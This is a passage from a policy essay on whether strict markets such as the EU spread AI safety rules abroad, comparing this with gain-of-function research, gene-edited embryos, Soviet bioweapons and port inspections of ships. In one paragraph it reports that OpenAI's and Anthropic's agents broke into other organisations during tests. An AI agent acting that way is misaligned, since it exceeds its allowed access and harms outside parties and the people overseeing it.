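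The last two proposals could serve either purpose. A safety motive would be more credible if the authorities applied the same capability test to open and closed models and approved any that passed. A rule that singled out open-weight models or Chinese companies regardless of their test results would look more like protection from competition. Loke thinks the companies have both motives, which is probably true. Open-weight models carry real risks, so a rule against the most dangerous ones could be justified even if its supporters profited from it.

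Companies' behavior before any law compels them is another clue. Anthropic asks for a wait of 60 to 90 days but itself waits 14, which might be hypocrisy or only reflect the disadvantage of waiting alone. Limiting what evaluators can see is harder to excuse, because their access barely slows a company's work. According to thezvi, developers are giving evaluators some access but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

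## Whether strict markets raise safety standards abroad

A developer that is slow to give outside evaluators the access it promised might move faster if a large market made that access a condition of sale. If making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, the developer may also follow that market's rule everywhere, so customers in laxer countries would get the safer product too. Trade would then spread strict rules rather than cause a race to the bottom.

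### California's limits on car exhaust

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the way a strict market can raise standards elsewhere. US federal law lets California set its own limits on car exhaust, and the state is too large a market for most carmakers to give up. Once a company has designed a cleaner engine for California, putting it in every car may cost less than building two kinds.

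Companies that already meet a strict rule may also want their government to impose it on their competitors. In the 1980s, German carmakers exported heavily to the United States, which had stricter exhaust limits than Europe, so they knew how to build cleaner cars. When German voters began to worry about acid rain, Germany pressed the European Commission for stricter limits, which gave German carmakers an advantage over some European rivals.

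Perkins and Neumayer (2010) recount this case in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* and test whether it is typical, using exhaust standards in a large sample of developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. So did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. Earlier studies found mixed results, but most looked at trade in all goods with all partners, which is weak evidence of how strict car markets influence standards. These are correlations, and a government might tighten its standards for other reasons.

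The effect seems much weaker outside products like cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. California had at most a minor influence on other states, and even its immediate neighbours did not seem to follow it. One likely reason is that much of this spending goes on factories, and a factory in Nevada can sell its goods in California however much it pollutes. Selling an AI model resembles selling a car, but training and internally testing one are more like running a factory.

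### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford applied Vogel's idea to the EU. The Brussels effect is the spread of a large market's strict rules abroad because companies adopt them worldwide or other governments copy them. Bradford named the effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and argued in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that it requires five conditions.

| Condition | Reason | Frontier AI in the EU |
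|---|---|---|
| A large market | Companies would otherwise leave | Met: roughly a fifth of world spending on AI in 2021 |
| Regulatory capacity | Someone has to write and enforce the rules | Partly met: the powers are new |
| Strict rules | A laxer rule than others have changes nothing abroad | Met against US federal policy, less so against California |
| Targets that cannot leave | A company could otherwise move the regulated activity | Met for customers, not for research and training |
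| Products that companies cannot split by market | A company could otherwise make a separate European version | Depends on how the company complies |

Bradford stresses that companies often adopt a foreign market's rules even when their own governments don't copy them. Many American companies follow European privacy rules although Congress has never passed an equivalent law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) cite a study of popular websites, 58% of which gave American users the rights, drawn from the EU's privacy law, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had also adopted rules similar to that law.

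Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's conditions to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 20% to 22%, based on AI spending and on its share of the software market. Their lower bound was 15%, the EU's share of world output. These figures are from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to the market for frontier models. Still, most companies would be reluctant to give up a fifth of their sales.

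Customers are unlikely to leave a strict market to get a better chatbot, and a European business cannot avoid the Act simply by using an AI system from abroad, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU. But Bradford contrasts consumers with capital, which moves easily. A developer's new research projects are more like capital, and Siegmann and Anderljung warned that rules on research itself would probably drive some of it out of Europe.

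The EU's rules add most for models below the American states' size threshold and for harms that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. California already imposes similar duties on developers of the largest models, so the EU's rules add less for those models.

### When one model serves every market

A company can respond to a strict European rule by leaving the EU, by selling a compliant product everywhere, or by making a separate product for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung reduce the choice between the last two to a comparison of profits outside the EU. A company sells the European version everywhere if

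R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the company earns outside the EU with the European version, and R₂ is what it earns there with a separate one. V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs that grow with the number of customers. F is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' rules, and D is the cost of building and maintaining a second version.

Suppose a developer sells $20 billion a year outside the EU, and the European version would lose 1% of those sales, or $200 million, because it refuses more requests. If a second version requires a separate training run for $1 billion, the developer will sell the European version everywhere. If it only requires a filter on European users' requests, for $10 million, the developer will make two versions. (The numbers are invented, and other costs are ignored.)

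Making different versions of a product for different markets is often expensive for hardware but cheap for software. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Siegmann and Anderljung report that Tesla complied with a rule on driver assistance through a software update that limited some functions only in its European cars.

Suppose the EU required developers to test each model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to fix any problem before selling the model there. A developer could remove dangerous material from the training data. Customers everywhere would probably then get the safer version, because a second full training run is expensive. The developer could instead give the finished model some extra training to refuse requests for help with such weapons, which is cheaper to do for Europe alone. A filter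 that checks European users' requests is cheaper still, but it would protect nobody elsewhere.

The developer could also sell the model in other countries while it completes the EU test. If the new model earns $1 billion a month worldwide and the EU accounts for a fifth of that, a three-month delay everywhere costs $3 billion in sales, compared with $600 million for a delay only in the EU. Waiting everywhere also gives rivals more time to catch up. A rule that works by delaying release is therefore one of the least likely to spread abroad.

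The AI Act's main duties differ in how easily a company can confine them to Europe:

| Duty | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Test the model | Hardly, if it sells the same model elsewhere, because the results apply to every copy |
| Reduce the risks it finds | Yes with a filter, but not easily with changes early in training |
| Protect the model from theft | Hardly, because a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere |
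| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes |

Testing and security duties are the most likely to help people outside Europe. Even if a company responds to a test by adding a filter only in Europe, it still has a record of the danger. If it sells the unfiltered model elsewhere and someone is hurt, that record could count against it in court. Customers may also object to a double standard, as critics did when they accused Nestlé of selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

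### How the 2022 forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably apply some of the EU AI Act's rules worldwide. For general-purpose models, they said this depended on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance required changes early in development. The final Act covers them, but companies can meet many of its requirements with changes made late in development.

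It is hard to find a safeguard that a frontier developer adopted worldwide because of the EU. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs, and four more joined later. The EU's duties began only in August 2025, so the EU did not start this practice, though it may have made it harder for companies to drop their policies. Lancieri and colleagues judged a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy.

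The forecast was more accurate about governments. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the US federal government would copy the EU but thought American states might, and named California. California then passed a frontier law that has much in common with the EU's code. The similarity may not be due to copying, since CSIS attributed it to people and companies who took part in both processes, and Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that governments facing the same problem may also reach similar rules independently.

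Their description of China is more out of date. In 2022 they thought European rules were unlikely to change what Chinese companies sell, because the dominant companies operated mostly in China. People around the world now use Chinese open-weight models, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Chinese companies, among others, in August.

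### Signatures, withheld products and enforcement

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in July 2025, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the law, since the code is only one way to show compliance.

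The signatures are modest evidence for the Brussels effect. Most of the leading American developers chose to stay in the European market and accept its safety chapter, including xAI, which rejected the other chapters. But signing requires little change if a company already follows most of the safety chapter.

Some companies, including Meta and Apple, have kept products out of Europe instead. Lancieri and colleagues argue that these cases make the AI Act's influence abroad less certain. The profit comparison predicts that companies will delay releases only in Europe when a separate European schedule costs little, and such a delay gives customers elsewhere no added protection.

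The European AI Office began using its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests from late August 2026. In one, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model.

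OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned about safety. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the two companies had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, warned that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough.

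No fine against a frontier developer under the Act had become public by early December. A scientific panel of 60 experts now advises the Commission, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These additions partly satisfy Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity, which Siegmann and Anderljung had doubted the authorities would meet. Developers will learn how strict the rules are only when the Commission first orders a change to a model.

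The EU's newest ban shows how a rule can affect only Europe. On 2 December the EU prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An app store can hide an app from European users and keep it available elsewhere. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung expected bans to have little direct effect abroad, though a ban can still change what people elsewhere consider acceptable.

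### American trade pressure

Bradford argued that foreign governments can do little to stop the Brussels effect, because sanctions are an imperfect tool and companies comply for their own reasons. The Trump administration is testing that claim. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he said discriminated against American technology companies. In December 2025 his trade representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies.

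Those threats were mainly about taxes and rules for online platforms. The EU has kept its requirements for frontier developers, even when it delayed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026. Pressure could still make the Commission slower to open a case or more willing to settle one, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution. The threats also make any fine riskier for the EU, because retaliation might hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI.

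### Developers and uses beyond a market's reach

Unlike most national rules, a European rule on sales binds American, Chinese and European developers equally if they sell in Europe, so none of them loses ground to the others there by obeying it. In the race models, a common rule like this achieves far more than restraint by one developer. But a sales rule loses its force when a developer does not need to sell.

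The clearest gap is a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests, and Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. If she is right, the Commission could use a company's wish to sell in Europe to influence how it tests its models in San Francisco, which would extend the Brussels effect from products to their development. The Commission would still lack that influence over a model the company never intends to sell in Europe, such as one it keeps to speed up its own research.

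Pressure from the European market also does not extend to military use. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and an army that wants a powerful model will not give it up because Europeans cannot buy it. If countries are racing mainly for military advantage, the European market has little influence over the race.

Finally, some developers can do without European customers. A Chinese company can sell at home, and a state can pay for a model itself. The developer of an open-weight model may earn little from the Europeans who download it. Arab48 notes that an open licence does not exempt the most capable models from the Act's safety duties, but the Commission has little leverage over a developer with no European revenue, staff or assets.

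### Pooling the markets of middle powers

A larger market would be harder to abandon, and Perkins and Neumayer note that several smaller countries with similarly strict rules can act as one large market. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that proposes something similar for AI. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to join EU members in admitting only models that have passed pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr hope to have an agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

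There is no published figure for this group's share of demand for frontier AI, but its share of world output allows a rough estimate. Measured by purchasing power, the EU produces about 15% of world output and the other five countries together produce about 16%. If AI spending followed output, the group would account for about 30% of demand. India produces about half of the five countries' output and probably spends less on AI than its output suggests, while the EU's share of AI spending has been higher than its share of output. A range of 25% to 35% is therefore reasonable.

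Pooling markets does not make products harder to split by region. A developer always loses less by delaying release in one region than by delaying it everywhere, however large the region is, and a filter can cover six countries as easily as one. To change what a developer does elsewhere, the group would have to make market access depend on the developer's conduct worldwide, much as ports can turn away ships that break safety rules at sea. For example, it could refuse any model that was released anywhere before it passed the test.

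The group's size would then matter a great deal. Suppose a model would sell for one year and the test takes three months. Delaying the launch everywhere until the test is done would cost the developer 25% of the model's sales. Being shut out of the EU alone would cost about 20%, so the developer would skip the EU. Being shut out of a group with 30% of demand would cost more than the delay, so the developer would have the model tested.

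That calculation counts only sales. If the three-month wait also lowered the developer's chance of winning a prize worth ten years of sales by five percentage points, waiting would cost another half a year's sales, and the developer would rather lose the group's market. Countries that pool their markets can therefore enforce quick tests and audits, but they would struggle to impose a long delay on a developer that expects a very large reward for being first.

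The members would also have to stay together. Each would be tempted to admit a new model early so that its own businesses could use it while the others waited. Lancieri expects groups of like-minded countries to form but to face strong resistance, because their interests differ and so much is at stake. France, for example, is home to Mistral, while South Africa has no comparable developer to protect. The United States could offer early access to any member that left the group, or cut off those that stayed. It showed that it could cut off access when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026. Members that depend on American AI would have to be willing to do without the newest models for a while, or developers would have little reason to take the group's threat seriously.

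## Pathogen research, embryo editing and biological weapons

Governments have regulated dangerous biology for decades, but the rules differed between countries or nobody enforced them. A virologist who finds out how bird flu could spread between humans can gain funding and fame. The first scientist to produce gene-edited children could hope for a place in history, and a state that secretly keeps biological weapons may gain a military advantage. Some people expect greater rewards from superintelligence, so the kinds of rules that failed to deter people in biology would probably come under more pressure in an AI race.

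### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen better at causing disease or spreading. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Members of an American advisory board agonised over the danger but voted to publish both papers, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Supporters told the NZ Herald that such studies help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds and choose viruses for vaccines. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks the studies have done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic.

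In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. The pause did not cover other pathogens. The government asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily, and agency heads could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security.

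The government expected to settle on a new policy within a year but took more than three. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 studies and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted 10 of them.

The pause covered American-funded research abroad, and it held up bird flu proposals by Fouchier, whose laboratory is in the Netherlands. But it did not prevent a foreign laboratory from doing the same work with its own government's money, or an American company from paying for it privately.

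According to ASBMB, an American society of biochemists, NIH also continued to fund some work with a foreign partner during the pause. It funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an NIH committee let experiments with hybrid coronaviruses go ahead. Some of those viruses later made specially bred mice sicker. Officials maintained that the pause didn't cover the work, while critics thought it was exactly what the pause should have stopped.

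NIH attached a special condition to the grant but enforced it poorly. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that NIH learned of enhanced virus growth only from a late progress report, which it did not follow up on until nearly two years after the report was due. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately, which EcoHealth disputes. After the Covid-19 outbreak, the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth could not obtain the institute's scientific records.

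This case shows that how well a funder's rule works depends on how officials classify an experiment and whether they can see what a foreign partner is doing. The research did not move to escape the pause, since NIH had awarded the grant several months earlier. The audit did not assess the science, and whether Covid-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident remains unresolved, but the weaknesses in oversight existed in either case.

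Scientists opposed to strict limits on pathogen research have warned that such limits drive the work to countries with weaker biosafety. *Chilly New York times*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, replies that the experiments have no practical value, so losing them would not hurt science. Even if that is right, a worthless experiment can still cause an outbreak after it moves abroad. Nobody appears to have counted the projects that moved because of the pause, so the share of research it drove abroad can't be calculated.

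CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on giving pathogens new abilities or removing existing ones. About half had an author with an American affiliation, which gives a rough idea of how much research American rules could affect. Most of this work is far less dangerous than the ferret experiments. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the advisory board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do gain-of-function research of concern. Because there are so few, a single laboratory outside the rules matters a great deal, but it should also be easier to bring them all under a common rule.

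### From a domestic pause to limits on foreign research

American policy has since turned to the danger of research abroad:

| Date | What the US government did at home | What it did about research abroad |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for some work on three kinds of virus | Applied the pause to foreign laboratories with US grants |
| December 2017 | Replaced the pause with case-by-case review | Reviewed foreign projects that sought US money |
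| January 2025 | NIH set out wider review rules | Barred funding for the riskiest categories in seven countries, including China and Russia |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding for dangerous work until a new policy was ready | Ordered an end to funding in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for dangerous work and required outside review of borderline cases | Banned funding for all life science research in countries of concern |

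The funding pause for gain-of-function research ended in 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists the seven countries.

President Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, treats unequal oversight as a danger in itself. It criticises earlier funding of research in China and other countries where the United States could not expect anyone to enforce biosafety rules. Grant recipients must certify that they do not run, join or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's rules. An institution can lose its federal grants over a violation and be barred from new ones for up to five years. In June 2025, NIH went further and ended support even for collaborations in which no money changed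 hands.

An American university therefore cannot avoid the rule by giving the riskiest experiment to a partner in Wuhan. But a Chinese laboratory can continue such work with Chinese money, and the United States will know less about it. The Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years before it stopped doing so. Cutting ties prevents American money from funding dangerous work, but the United States also loses any influence that came with the money.

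*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) still leaves gaps within the United States, although it covers far more than the 2014 pause did. It applies to any biological agent and lists seven dangerous outcomes. Institutions that receive federal money for life science research must report dangerous work funded by others. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without such funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require action by Congress. Purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, also remains legal unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

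The policy may also be too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. The society would prefer investment in safer laboratories and better training, though it welcomed the attempt to raise standards abroad. If the society is right, the strict country loses knowledge because of its rule, while foreign laboratories continue to create some of the risk.

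The pathogen case clearly supports the claim that one country's rule leaves dangerous work untouched elsewhere, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that the rule pushes work abroad. In response to the pause, the American virologist Troy Sutton told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research, according to the NZ Herald. Some scientists may change subject rather than move abroad, because they have families, equipment and colleagues where they are.

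### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. The medical benefit was small because fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing his sperm.

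He stood to gain far more than his patients did. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that he had acted for fame and profit, the state news agency Xinhua reported. He also had biotechnology companies in Shenzhen, and being first could have helped him build a business.

National rules on embryo editing varied less than the case might suggest. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues found policies on germline or heritable editing in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with some exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving edited embryos since late 2015. In 2003, China's health ministry banned the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction.

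China's weakness was in enforcing its rules. The 2003 rule was a ministry's technical standard, not a criminal law, and set no serious penalty for scientists who broke it. Hospitals relied largely on their own ethics committees, and He Jiankui's team forged an ethics approval. Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other men give blood in place of the fathers. Doctors who did not know about the editing then implanted the embryos.

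The deception harmed the families first. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development, which could mislead couples about what they were accepting. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and He Jiankui could not be sure that they had affected every cell. The three edited children, the last born in 2019, may be healthy, but nobody knows the long-term effects, and they could pass the changes to any children they have.

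More than 100 Chinese researchers condemned the experiment within about a day of the news, partly out of concern for the reputation of Chinese science. The organisers of a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, where He presented his work that week, called it irresponsible. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited children. But several American scientists had known of He's plans beforehand, and some had advised him against them without alerting the authorities.

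In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China's civil code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. A criminal law that took effect that March allows prison sentences of up to seven years in serious cases of implanting edited or cloned embryos.

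Foreign bans probably did not push He's work to China. He had studied in the United States but returned to China in 2012, years before the experiment, and his university post and companies were there. He also used forged papers, which he would not have needed if China's rule had openly allowed embryo editing. Ambition and a low chance of being caught explain the case better. American rules may still have mattered a little, since they would have made the experiment hard to carry out at an American clinic.

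A different fertility treatment gives a clearer example of regulatory arbitrage. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, reported the birth of a boy from an embryo made using healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply energy. His team created the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico, where Zhang said no rules prohibited the procedure. In 2017, after the birth, American regulators told him to stop marketing the technique. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American embryo-editing start-up, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

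Embryo editing has not produced a race to the bottom so far. China made its law stricter after the scandal, and when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, Russia's health ministry resisted. One reason may be that fame depends on other people's approval, so scientists could deny He Jiankui much of the recognition he wanted by condemning him. An AI developer whose model gives it a commercial or military advantage would keep that advantage even if every other developer disapproved.

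### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969 and destroyed its stocks by the time the treaty took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was also a founding member, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

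The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. The same laboratories and equipment can be used for medicines and weapons, so satellite photographs could not establish whether a site was developing weapons.

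Soviet leaders hoped for a weapon that their rivals had given up, but some of the pressure to develop one came from within the country. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and military money could help rebuild it. Scientists could therefore benefit from the programme even if the weapons never gave their country an advantage.

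On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which later showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

American officials suspected an accident at a weapons site, but they could not inspect the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for the American ban, found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. He led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) traced where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. The team counted 66 deaths among 77 identified patients, but Alibek believed that more than 100 people had died. In 1992,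 Boris Yeltsin, who had led the regional Communist Party in 1979 and was now Russia's president, acknowledged that the military was responsible.

Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he joined an official visit to American sites and found old weapons facilities abandoned or converted. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, though it is unclear how much those reports influenced Soviet decisions.

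It is unclear whether this was a trust game, in which proof of American restraint would have persuaded Soviet leaders to disarm. Alibek's beliefs are consistent with a trust game, but such proof would not have ended the ambitions of the Soviet military and its scientists.

### How an equal rule became unequal

The treaty asked the same of both countries, but cheating was easier for one of them. A government gains from cheating when

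g > q × L

Here g is the value of the forbidden activity, q is the chance of exposure and L is what exposure would cost. Suppose that secret weapons are worth 2 points to each of two countries, and exposure would cost either one 10. A country with a free press, an inquisitive legislature and scientists who can speak out might face a 50% chance of exposure. Its expected loss is 5 points, so it complies. A closed country with a 5% chance expects to lose only 0.5 points, so it cheats. (The numbers are invented.)

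Inspections matter most in the closed country, where cheating is otherwise unlikely to be exposed. With these numbers, they would only need to raise the chance of exposure above 20% to make cheating a bad choice. In practice, information came from people who left. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

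Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention as a whole, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The convention still has no inspectors. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

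The Soviet case is the best evidence of the three that a rule can fail when both sides sign the same text but only one follows it. It also shows why verification matters for any AI agreement. But the known victims were Soviet citizens, and the United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned of the deception. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had considered biological weapons of limited military use, so it gave up little by keeping its promise. A government that gave up a lead in advanced AI would probably think it had given up much more, and might abandon its promise on far weaker evidence that a rival was cheating.

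## Ships, nuclear reactors and the ozone layer

Foreign inspectors could not enter the Soviet laboratories that made biological weapons. Ships are easier to check because they have to call at ports, where the host country can detain dangerous ships or turn them away. Governments have also narrowed the differences between their rules on nuclear reactors and ozone-destroying chemicals, mostly by requiring laxer countries to meet a standard before they could get something they wanted.

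### Ship registries and port inspections

A ship is subject to the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, known as its flag state. Many countries register only ships with local owners, but open registries, such as those of Liberia and Panama, accept ships from anywhere for a fee. An owner in Athens can change a tanker's flag without changing its route or crew, or moving the office. An open registry earns more by attracting more ships, so it has a reason to overlook defects. This form of regulatory arbitrage is very cheap compared with moving a frontier AI developer.

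Treaties set minimum safety standards for ships, but ports traditionally left enforcement to the country where a ship was registered, as the US National Academies explain. Two disasters made coastal countries less willing to accept this. *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), by the marine spill adviser ITOPF, records that the Torrey Canyon spilled 119,000 tonnes of oil off Britain in 1967 and the Amoco Cadiz spilled 223,000 tonnes off Brittany in 1978. Both ships were registered in Liberia. Stricter registration might not have prevented either wreck, since the Torrey Canyon's captain misjudged his course and the Amoco Cadiz lost its steering.

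In 1982, 14 ministers signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which commits their ports to inspecting foreign ships. Each country aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited. Because ships call at many ports, these inspections reached 85% to 95% of them, according to the Paris MoU's *1997 Annual Report*. If ports chose ships at random, a ship that made eight visits would have a 90% chance of at least one inspection. Inspectors share their results in a database, and they detain a dangerous ship until it is fit to sail. From 1993 the group published a list of flags with poor safety records, and in 1994 it began to name ships that inspectors had detained repeatedly. Since 1998 its ports have refused entry to ships that lack a required safety management certificate.

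The Paris agreement let ports enforce existing treaties without creating new safety standards, even against ships whose flag states had not joined those treaties. Owners could still register ships in countries with lax rules, but doing so no longer protected a dangerous ship from enforcement if it traded with Europe.

The table gives the share of inspections that ended in detention, calculated from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 1999* and *Port State Control* (2026).

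| Flag | 1997–99 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Belize | 31.4% | 13.5% |
| Turkey | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Malta | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Cyprus | 10.8% | 3.0% |
| Panama | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Liberia | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| All flags | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Detention rates depend on how inspectors work as well as on how safe the ships are. The overall rate tripled between 1991 and 1995, from 3.7% to 11.2%, while the ports were tightening their controls. It later fell, even though inspectors now concentrate more on risky ships than they did in the 1990s, which should push the rate up. The fall therefore probably reflects safer ships.

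Besides port inspections, some of these flags faced pressure from EU membership talks. After the Maltese-flagged tanker Erika broke up off France in December 1999, the European Commission pledged to use the talks this way, according to the shipping news site Marine Link's *Malta One Of Five Flags Responsible For Half U.K. Ship Detentions* (2000). Malta and Cyprus were candidates and joined in 2004. Panama was not a candidate, but it still reached the Paris agreement's "white list" of good flags in 2010.

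The open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accounted for about 14% of inspections in 1997–99 and 35% in 2023–25. Owners can still save on taxes and wages by choosing such a flag, but they can no longer save as much by neglecting the ship. Lax flags remain available. In 2023–25, inspectors detained Cameroon-flagged ships in 32% of inspections and Tanzania-flagged ships in 29%. But flags that the Paris agreement rates as very high risk now account for only about 1% of inspections, down from 12% in the late 1990s.

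Port inspectors cannot check ships that never enter their ports. The Paris MoU warns that possibly substandard ships now pass along its members' coasts without stopping, and that more ships use false flags and forged certificates. The overall detention rate has also risen, from 3.3% in 2010 to 4.2% in 2025.

### The double-hull rule

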